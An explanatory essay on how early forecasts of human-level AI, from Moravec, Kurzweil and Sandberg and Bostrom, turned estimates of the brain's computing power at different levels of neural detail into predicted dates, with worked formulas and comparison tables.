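# How the Assumed Level of Neural Detail Shaped Early Forecasts of AI's Arrival

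## How an estimate of the brain's computing power becomes a date

Forecasts of artificial intelligence based on the brain compare how much computing a human brain does with how much a machine of a given price can do. Between the 1970s and 2014, several authors, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth in machines' computing power. They used the year when the machine would catch up as a guide to when human-level AI, or a working software copy of a brain, might arrive. Published estimates for the brain ranged from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, a span of 31 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

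Much of that spread comes from the level of detail, meaning the smallest unit that a model of the brain represents separately, such as a group of neurons, one neuron, a patch of a neuron's membrane, or a molecule. A model with smaller units has more of them and usually needs more computation. It is less clear how much the choice of level also explains the disagreement over dates, since a date also depends on hardware trends, budgets and software.

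### Neurons, synapses and the lack of a natural unit

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron collects signals from other cells through branching dendrites and sends its own signal along a long axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron, usually at a dendrite. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in all.

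Neurons use electrical and chemical signals. Ion channels, which are pores in the cell's membrane, open and close to let charged atoms through. When the voltage across the membrane reaches a threshold, a particular set of channels opens and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or nerve impulse, travels down the axon and can cause synapses to release chemicals that push the receiving cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarize the size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience.

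A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. Some neurons can exceed 100, but rates recorded in living brains are mostly between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1.

Much of a neuron's signaling depends on proteins, including ion channels and the receptors that detect the chemicals released at a synapse. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the most systematic of the early studies, cites about 200 chemical species involved in strengthening and weakening synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that many of these perform the same few core functions redundantly.

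Computers have accepted units of speed. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and FLOP/s counts these per second. Older forecasts use MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or "operations" (ops). Brains have no accepted unit, and estimates differ in how much computation they assign to a single spike arriving at a single synapse. If all that matters is adding a weight to a voltage, the spike counts as one FLOP. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar also counted the time course of the synapse's response, at 40 FLOPs. Kurzweil, in one upper estimate, allowed 1,000 calculations to cover interactions among the dendrites. Estimates can also either count computation only when a spike arrives or update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, a synapse that receives one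 spike per second needs a thousand updates per second instead of one.

Models of whole neurons vary just as much. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which leaves out dendrites and synapses. The simplest spiking model requires 5 FLOPs per millisecond of simulated time, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the ion channels, requires 1,200. Izhikevich's own model requires 13 and can reproduce 21 features of real firing patterns, against 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. A model can evidently capture a lot with little computation, at least if firing patterns are what matters.

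Carlsmith compares looking for the brain's true FLOP/s to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge across the same river, but the steel bridge itself has no brick count. The same problem arises in Carlsmith's example of an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, running the game Donkey Kong. Someone could reproduce the way the chip plays by copying its transistors, its logic gates or its overall architecture, and the operation count would differ each time. Any figure for the brain's speed therefore applies to a particular model of the brain, or to a program that does some of the brain's work.

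### The ladder of levels

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a faithful software model of it. John Fiala, a participant, introduced eleven levels of detail for emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for their roadmap. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

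| Level | Name | What the model represents or adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional modules, wired in the pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firing, and synapses whose state changes |
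| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages across the membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
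| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Level 5 requires a compartment model, which divides each neuron into many small electrical segments and computes the voltage in each. Modellers commonly make the segments short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours. In a heavily branching cell, this can require segments of 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 segments per neuron.

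Going down the ladder raises the cost in two ways, because small things are both numerous and fast. The speed required is roughly

C = number of units × operations per unit per step × steps per second.

A model needs time steps of about a millisecond or less to capture the timing of spikes. Ion channels open in a tenth of a millisecond, and following individual channels and enzymes would require steps 10 to 1,000 times shorter still. This is how the computing power required in the roadmap rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at level 3 to 10⁴³ FLOP/s at level 10.

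Modeling the brain at a higher, less detailed level takes less computing but more understanding. Physicists understand basic mechanics well, but nobody can yet write down all the functions of a brain region. A low-level model needs enormous quantities of simple facts, such as which molecules are where, while a high-level one needs a small quantity of very complicated facts, such as the content of mental processes.

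### When a coarse level is enough

A forecaster can ignore the brain's finer detail only if its larger-scale behaviour can be predicted without it. This condition is called scale separation, and it holds when processes at very different sizes, speeds or energies can be treated separately. *Approximating Reality*, in American Scientist, gives the example of epidemiologists who modelled the spread of COVID-19 without a full account of the virus's biology, because one parameter, the reproduction number, stood in for it. Similarly, the logic operations in a computer chip don't depend on the exact currents, so a programmer can emulate an old machine by copying its bits and ignoring its electronics.

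Sandberg and Bostrom give turbulence as their example of a system whose large-scale behaviour nobody can predict without simulating the small scale, because small eddies in a turbulent fluid affect large ones. Hillerbrand (2015) argues more generally, in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, that knowing a thing consists of its parts doesn't guarantee that a description of the parts will yield numbers for the whole. According to her, it can do so only where the model has scale separation.

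Experiments have to settle whether the brain has a level below which a model can leave out the details, and where that level is. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cutoff might lie at the synapse, if a simple rule for its effect on signals can replace its chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They think a higher cutoff, at columns of neurons instead of single neurons, is less likely. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This is evidence against averaging over groups of neurons, at least in some circumstances, but it doesn't show how much of a neuron's interior a model has to include.

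In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and already interested in emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central, unresolved question. If emulation requires simulating individual atoms, it is probably out of reach altogether.

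### Emulation and functional match

All of this matters most for an emulation, a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some level as well as its outward behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation formally. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I its input. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with its own rules F and G *simulates* the brain if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state produce the same outputs, within a tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

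Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

For many purposes, a forecaster interested in AI may need only a functional match, which is a program that does the same job as a piece of brain by whatever method takes the least computation. Moravec's estimate from the retina is of this type, since it is based on the computation needed to reproduce the retina's output, not to simulate its cells. A functional match doesn't need scale separation inside the neuron, because it doesn't reproduce the neuron's workings, and it can take far less computation than an emulation. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two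 32-bit numbers in one's head, which takes the brain a great many spikes and a computer one FLOP. But the brain evolved for other things, and its methods may be much harder to beat at tasks such as recognizing objects.

Many estimates fall between the two types. They are based on counts of synapses and spikes, as an estimate for an emulation would be, but they are meant only for a machine that performs as well as a person. Carlsmith treats such counts as evidence that a certain speed is enough, given the right software, not that it is necessary. On that reading, a high figure from a detailed model doesn't rule out AI on a much slower machine.

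### From a speed to a year

Turning a speed into a date takes three more numbers. Let P be the speed that one dollar buys in some base year, B the budget in dollars, and T the decade time, which is the number of years hardware takes to improve tenfold per dollar. In the base year the budget buys a speed of P × B. After t years it buys P × B × 10^(t/T). Setting this equal to the required speed C and solving for t gives

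**year = base year + T × log₁₀(C / (P × B)).**

The logarithm is the number of orders of magnitude still missing. In an example with invented numbers, a dollar in 2000 buys 10⁶ operations per second and the project has $1 million, so P × B is 10¹² operations per second. The brain model needs 10¹⁶, which is 10⁴ times as much. The logarithm of 10⁴ is 4, and hardware improves tenfold every four years, so the date is 2000 + 4 × 4 = 2016.

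The table varies the speed required and the decade time (own calculation).

| Speed required (C) | Shortfall in 2000 | Date if T = 4 years | Date if T = 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | 2016 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10⁵ | 2020 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10⁷ | 2028 | 2056 |
| 10²² | 10¹⁰ | 2040 | 2080 |

Multiplying C by ten adds one to the logarithm and so adds exactly T years to the date, whatever the starting value of C. A thousandfold error in C shifts the date by 12 years if hardware improves quickly and by 24 if it improves slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that an extra order of magnitude added only about five years to their dates, so "exact numbers are not necessary".

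That seems fair for an uncertainty of one or two orders of magnitude, but it is much less reassuring across all the levels of detail. The lowest and highest published figures differ by 31 orders of magnitude, which adds 124 years if T is four and 248 if T is eight (own calculation). The formula also assumes that T stays constant, and the most demanding levels need the trend to hold longest. The semiconductor industry's roadmap, as Sandberg and Bostrom described it, extended only to 2022.

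### The other choices in a forecast

Besides the level of neural detail, a forecaster has to choose a hardware trend, and historical data support several. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated decade times, the time a tenfold improvement takes, of 3.7 years for supercomputer speed per dollar, 3.9 for supercomputer speed regardless of price, and 6.4 for commodity machines. Fits to different twenty-year stretches of data on MIPS per dollar gave decade times from 3.5 to 8.7 years, with the slowest progress in the 1970s and 1980s. Other authors quote doubling times, which can be multiplied by 3.32 to get decade times. Doubling every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law, means a decade time of about five years.

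The starting price is also uncertain. Around 2007, a billion FLOP/s cost $48 on Microwulf, a "personal supercomputer", and more than $496 on a Sun mainframe. Choosing one machine over the other moves the forecast date by a decade.

The budget affects the date as much as the brain estimate does, but in the opposite direction, so a thousandfold larger budget exactly cancels a thousandfold larger C. A forecaster who assumes a $1 billion national project instead of a $1 million laboratory machine brings the date forward by three decade times, even with the same brain estimate.

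The last choice is how much delay to allow for scanning and software. An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a way of turning the images into model parameters, and a computer to run the result. Sandberg and Bostrom considered turning images into parameters the hardest and least understood step. Some synapses, for instance, are "silent" and pass on no signal until stimulation activates them, yet they look the same as working ones under the electron microscope. If scanning and software develop while computers improve, the forecast date is when the last of the three is ready. If programmers can make progress only once they have the machine, the time they need is added to the hardware date. Computer hardware improves fairly regularly because it has a mass market, while scanning depends on research money and small groups, so its progress is harder to extrapolate. That is probably one reason so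 many forecasts focus on hardware.

The formula gives the date of hardware parity, when a machine of a stated price reaches the computing speed attributed to the brain. This is not the same event as the arrival of AI, and even the hardware needs more than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single recent graphics chip is fast enough for a simplified model of a mouse brain, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the chip has only 0.288 terabytes.

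Someone also has to produce the software, and in machine learning that takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it uses to label one picture. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized that hardware was not enough and gave separate arguments that software would follow, so their dates for AI depend on those arguments too.

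## Forecasts scaled up from the retina

Moravec spent decades writing programs that let robots steer by camera, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University. The programs did some of the work that an eye does, and he knew how many instructions they took. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) used those instruction counts to convert amounts of nervous tissue into equivalent computing power. The resulting estimate is therefore of the computing power needed to match the brain's function, not to emulate the brain.

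### The 1998 calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre is the axon of one ganglion cell, which signals differences in light, over space or over time, in its own small patch of the image. Moravec treated this output as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

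10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at about 100,000 times the retina's. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching all of it takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He remarked that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed spikes in a second. Even the simplest spiking model in Izhikevich's comparison needs 5,000 FLOPs per simulated second, not counting synapses. Moravec's estimate assumes very efficient programs that each imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons, using a million instructions per second.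 His only argument for that group size was that almost all nervous systems contain subassemblies that big. Bostrom later used 10¹⁴ as the lower bound in his own forecast.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, or 1/30 of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, in which case he and Deep Blue were about equal in the computing power they applied to chess as well as in how well they played.

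The check is weak because no independent evidence sets the efficiency at 1/30. If the brain's speed were 10¹⁶, Kasparov's efficiency would be about 1/3,000, which sounds no less plausible. Moravec also put people's speed at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, which on the same scale is an efficiency of less than 10⁻¹⁴ (own calculation). If efficiency varies that much between tasks, a chess match can't be used to determine whether the brain's speed is 10¹³ or 10¹⁶.

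A second check compared memory with speed. Computers have usually had about a megabyte of memory per MIPS, and a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses storing one byte each would have the same ratio. But one byte per synapse was a guess, and there is no strong reason to expect brains to have the same ratio as the computers people buy.

### From 10¹² to 10¹⁴

Moravec had by then been making such forecasts for more than twenty years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they had changed. The table combines that account with the original texts. Where he gave a number of years, the table shows the year of writing plus that number.

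| Year of forecast | Speed of the brain | Basis | Machine assumed | Date for the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Switching operations | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
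| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by weight | Personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) calculated the switching estimate by assuming 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. He rated the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, at no more than 10⁷ bits per second. By this estimate, the brain was "about a million times" as powerful as the PDP-10, which ran roughly a million instructions per second. That puts the brain at about 10¹² instructions per second.

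A more detailed model can give a lower figure if the unit of computing also changes. Moravec's 1970s estimate modeled single neurons, while the 1998 estimate modeled groups of a thousand, yet the earlier figure was a hundred times lower. The raw counts are close, at 4 × 10¹³ switches and 10¹⁴ instructions. Most of the difference comes from rounding and from the conversion between units, because in the 1970s Moravec counted one computer instruction as equal to nearly ten switches.

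The 1978 essay also contained an early version of the retina argument. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex works as intensively as the retina and is a thousand operations deep. At ten images a second, human vision would then apply 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point image. A carefully hand-coded PDP-10 program took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture.

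Moravec's dates in the 1970s depended on very cheap computers or very large budgets. He remembered the original plan as costing billions, including in the preface to his 1998 book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*). The 1978 essay was more optimistic. It priced a small computer, somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, at $1,000 and assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper in five years and another ten times cheaper in the next five. On those assumptions, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines in ten years.

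By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up on a crash programme and an AI supercomputer, and he redid the brain estimate more carefully for his book *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He put the retina at 10⁹ operations per second and the brain at 10¹³. He says in his retrospective that he scaled up by neuron count, but that can't be the whole explanation if he used the counts in his 1998 paper. Those counts, 10⁸ neurons in the retina and 10¹¹ in the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and a brain estimate of 10¹² (own calculation). In the 1990s he switched from neuron count to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

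The 1988 book forecasts a machine capable of 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 at a price of $10 million, and by 2030 at $1,000. The ten-thousandfold difference in price accounts for the entire 20-year gap, at about five years per factor of ten. Raising Moravec's brain estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ would have produced the same delay (own calculation). The 1998 paper has a similar gap, with supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars becoming powerful enough within a decade and home computers only in the 2020s.

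The tenfold increase in the brain estimate between the two books hardly moved the date, because Moravec also had a faster hardware trend by then. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A $1,600 laptop of 1999 ran at a little over 500 MIPS, so a machine at that price had to become about 200,000 times faster to match the new brain estimate, which takes 17.6 doublings. It would get there in 2017 if each doubling took a year, in 2025 if each took 18 months and in 2034 if each took two years (own calculation). The choice of trend therefore changes the date by up to 17 years, while the rise from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ delays it by three to seven years.

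### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Later writers have disagreed about what the 1988 book forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Moravec's defenders replied that this misrepresented him, and the text supports them. The year 2010 appears in a conditional sentence about hardware, which says that a $10 million supercomputer would have the required power before then if computers kept improving at the same rate. The relevant section's heading gives 40 years for human equivalence, which means 2028. Moravec's own summary from 1998 also gives 40 years, although it puts the price of the computer at $10,000.

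Moravec expected robots with the abilities of a reptile by about 2010. *The Universal Robot*, an essay from the early 1990s, suggested that machines with reptile-like senses and movement might be possible within a decade. *Rise of the Robots*, from the end of the 1990s, predicted lizard-like household robots by 2010 and robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. His dates for human-level AI weren't entirely consistent, since in 1998 he also wrote of working towards "AI around 2020", but none of them was 2010.

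Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, though. If computing power is what holds AI back, the first machine with enough of it should matter, whatever it costs. Moravec's answer was that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available. A reader, David Villa, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998) that making one might be worth the money just to prove it could be done. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the people with that much money saw no need.

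Grace (2015) also questioned the $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 "brain" that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, a tiny fraction of a wage. Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, which brings Moravec's date forward by a little over a decade. This seems the better argument, because a machine doesn't have to be as cheap as a home computer to compete with a worker. Part of the delay in Moravec's forecast therefore came from a budget that was too low.

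The hardware arrived on time or early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, which is at least four years too late. In 2009 the Foresight Institute's *HEPP* noted that graphics chips offered about two trillion FLOP/s for roughly $500. At about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per $1,000, they were within a factor of three of the 1988 requirement two decades before the deadline (own calculation). Graphics chips reach such speeds only on suitable tasks, so the comparison somewhat overstates their performance. Still, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) is right to call the 1988 hardware forecast remarkably accurate.

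The AI that Moravec forecast did not arrive when the hardware did. Grace converted his estimate of 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that renting that much computing in 2015 cost around $3 an hour. If the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Either Moravec's estimate was too low or software needed more time, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

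Moravec's fellow commentators had raised the software problem in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because they expected speed to be the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec answered that reasoning programs had only skimmed the conscious surface of thought. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge.

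Moravec then offered a small model, which assumed that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Each researcher will have enough computing power in year 20. If the same money instead supports ten researchers with $10 million machines, they will have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still left out the essential parts, which were how many trials AI would take and how their rate depended on researchers and computers. Without those, Moravec's calculation estimates when the hardware will be available, but any date for AI itself is a guess.

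The last version of the forecast was Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec's update of his 1999 article, which the magazine put online in 2009. He expected the gap between personal computers and the brain to close in "only about 20 or 30 years". The 1999 version gave 30 or 40 years, which ends at almost the same time, and in both versions he expected human-level robots by 2040. Grace read the 2008 estimate as a longer forecast than before, apparently because cost reductions had slowed. But the remark about cost reductions is also in the 1999 text, and it meant that robot builders had started buying faster computers instead of cheaper ones, not that computing per dollar had stopped improving.

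However, Moravec's own hardware figures had fallen behind the 1990s trend of yearly doubling. He gave about 1,000 MIPS for a fast desktop in 1999 and 10,000 for a home computer in 2008, a tenfold gain in nine years. Yearly doubling would have produced a gain of about 500 times (own calculation). He could still keep his forecast of 2040 because it had never followed strictly from that trend.

### Is the retina a fair sample of the brain?

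The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed that each ganglion cell's computation takes 100 additions and repeats 100 times per second, so a million cells perform 10¹⁰ additions per second. He then scaled up from the retina to the brain by neuron count. Taking the brain to have 10¹⁰ to 10¹² neurons, he multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

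Merkle noted that his estimate agreed well with Moravec's, but the agreement doesn't strongly confirm either one. Merkle's range covers two orders of magnitude, and his estimate of the retina's computing speed is ten times Moravec's because he assumed 100 repetitions per second instead of ten. He also took his figures for the ganglion cells from Tom Binford, another computer vision researcher, so both estimates relied on expertise in computer vision and on the retina.

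In the 1998 commentary, Sandberg doubted that this tissue was typical. The retina is highly optimized and has a regular, repetitive structure. It also has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought his figure could be too high, because vision is important and the retina has to be thin enough to see through, so evolution may have packed unusually much computation into it. But the figure could also be too low, since evolution may have found better solutions for the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be thin.

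The choice between volume and neuron count has a more definite effect. Moravec estimates 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina's 10⁸ neurons, or ten per neuron, while his estimate for the brain works out to 1,000 per neuron. Scaling by volume therefore assigns a brain neuron a hundred times as much computation as a retinal one. Scaling by neuron count would reduce the brain's total to 10¹² instructions per second (own calculation) and, at four or five years per factor of ten, bring the date forward by eight to ten years.

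Sandberg preferred neuron counts, but concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Counting neurons actually gives a smaller ratio of brain to retina, which makes 10¹⁴ too large. Moravec defended volume on evolutionary grounds. Supporting two small neurons takes about as many of an animal's resources as supporting one that is twice as large, so natural selection should maximize computing per unit of volume, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a good reason to expect a brain neuron to compute more than a retinal one, but it doesn't show that it computes a hundred times as much. Volume also includes the brain's long-distance wiring, which has little counterpart inside the retina.

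Even the volume ratio depends on how much of the retina is counted. In the 1999 article, Moravec described the retina as about two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick, but counted only the tenth of a millimetre that contains image-processing circuitry. That layer weighs 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times heavier. If he had included the full thickness, the ratio would have been about 10,000 and the estimate would have been 10¹³ (own calculation).

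Paul Hughes, another commentator, objected that Moravec ignored the machinery inside neurons. He argued that if microtubules, the protein tubes of the cell's internal skeleton, took part in computing, the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. The physicist Włodzisław Duch answered that he saw no evidence that they did. Moravec replied that he had started from the performance of the whole retina, so his figure already accounted for whatever mechanisms produce that performance, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

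That is the main advantage of a functional match, but it depends on having a complete list of functions. Physiologists have since found that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Some ganglion cells anticipate where a moving object will be, and others respond when a regular series of flashes stops. A program that also reproduced these functions would need more than 100 instructions per detection, though the factor could be small. If it were ten, the whole-brain estimate would rise to 10¹⁵ and the date would move later by one decade time, about four or five years.

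The number of instructions also depends on how the program is written. In the 1978 essay, Moravec estimated that the same vision operations would take 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s if he wrote them in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, instead of machine code. If the machines were rewired for the task, it would take far fewer, perhaps only one. The minimum computation for a task therefore changes with the methods available, and scaling up a figure based on skilled hand-coding means assuming that programmers will eventually be equally efficient for the rest of the brain.

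An estimate from hearing supports Moravec's total. Kurzweil reported that Lloyd Watts, an engineer who modelled early auditory processing, needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. Kurzweil assumed that the regions responsible contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. This is better evidence than a second retina estimate would be, because it comes from a different sense and a larger piece of tissue. But Kurzweil scaled by neuron count and Moravec by volume. If both had used neuron count, their totals would have differed by a factor of a hundred. Both estimates also start from early sensory processing, which is weak evidence about the regions used for planning or language.

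Sandberg also based an estimate on groups of neurons. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of around 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. With 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The level of detail was similar, but Sandberg counted the signals between groups, while Moravec counted the instructions needed to reproduce the groups' results. Moravec rejected counts like Sandberg's because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

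## Forecasts from counting synapses, nerve impulses and molecules

Other forecasters built up the brain's speed from its parts, by multiplying three numbers:

**speed = number of parts × events per part per second × operations per event.**

These estimates usually multiply the number of synapses in the brain by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one. The same calculation works for proteins, or for anything else in the brain that changes state. Unlike Moravec's estimate from the retina, it doesn't need a working program for comparison, so anyone with a neuroscience textbook can do it. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether the events being counted contribute to thought.

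### Kurzweil's two brain estimates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by 2019. In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, he predicted the same speed at the same price in about 20 years. He added that people disputed the software more than the hardware.

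Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second is a maximum, because he later explained it as a reset time of five milliseconds, the shortest interval before a connection can fire again. At Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same connections would handle only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second. That is 200 to 2,000 times fewer, and at five years per factor of ten it makes the hardware date 12 to 17 years earlier (own calculation). Both estimates use the same level of detail, so a disagreement about firing rates can move a date as far as a disagreement about the level of detail.

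Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives separate estimates for two purposes. The first is functional simulation, his name for a functional match. For this, he scaled up from models of single brain regions, as Moravec had. Estimates based on the retina and on Watts's work on hearing both came to 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

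The second purpose is uploading, or emulating a particular person's brain. For this he went back to counting synapses. His 10¹⁴ connections, each resetting in five milliseconds, carry about 10¹⁶ signals per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal, to capture the complicated interactions in the dendrites, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second. His 1999 estimate of the brain's full computing speed used almost the same number of signals but only one calculation for each, so the thousandfold increase comes entirely from the calculations allowed per signal.

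| Purpose | Calculations per second | Hardware for $1,000 | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | Machine passes the Turing test by 2029 |
| Uploading | 10¹⁹ | Early 2030s | Successful uploading by the end of the 2030s |

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Kurzweil's date for a machine to pass allows researchers about a decade after the hardware arrives to work out the brain's methods. He kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), again predicting human-level AI by 2029.

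In the table, the thousandfold difference between the estimates for functional simulation and uploading shifts the date by about ten years. Kurzweil's assumptions about machines shift it by about as much. His price trend alone gave 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025, but he moved this to about 2020 because builders could use special-purpose chips or borrow idle computers over the internet. He thought special-purpose chips could improve price-performance a thousandfold, the same factor that separates the two estimates.

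Kurzweil didn't think errors in his estimate of the brain's complexity mattered much. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil replied that underestimating it by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a million by 17 years and a billion by 26 years. By 2005 he had cut these delays to eight, 15 and 21 years.

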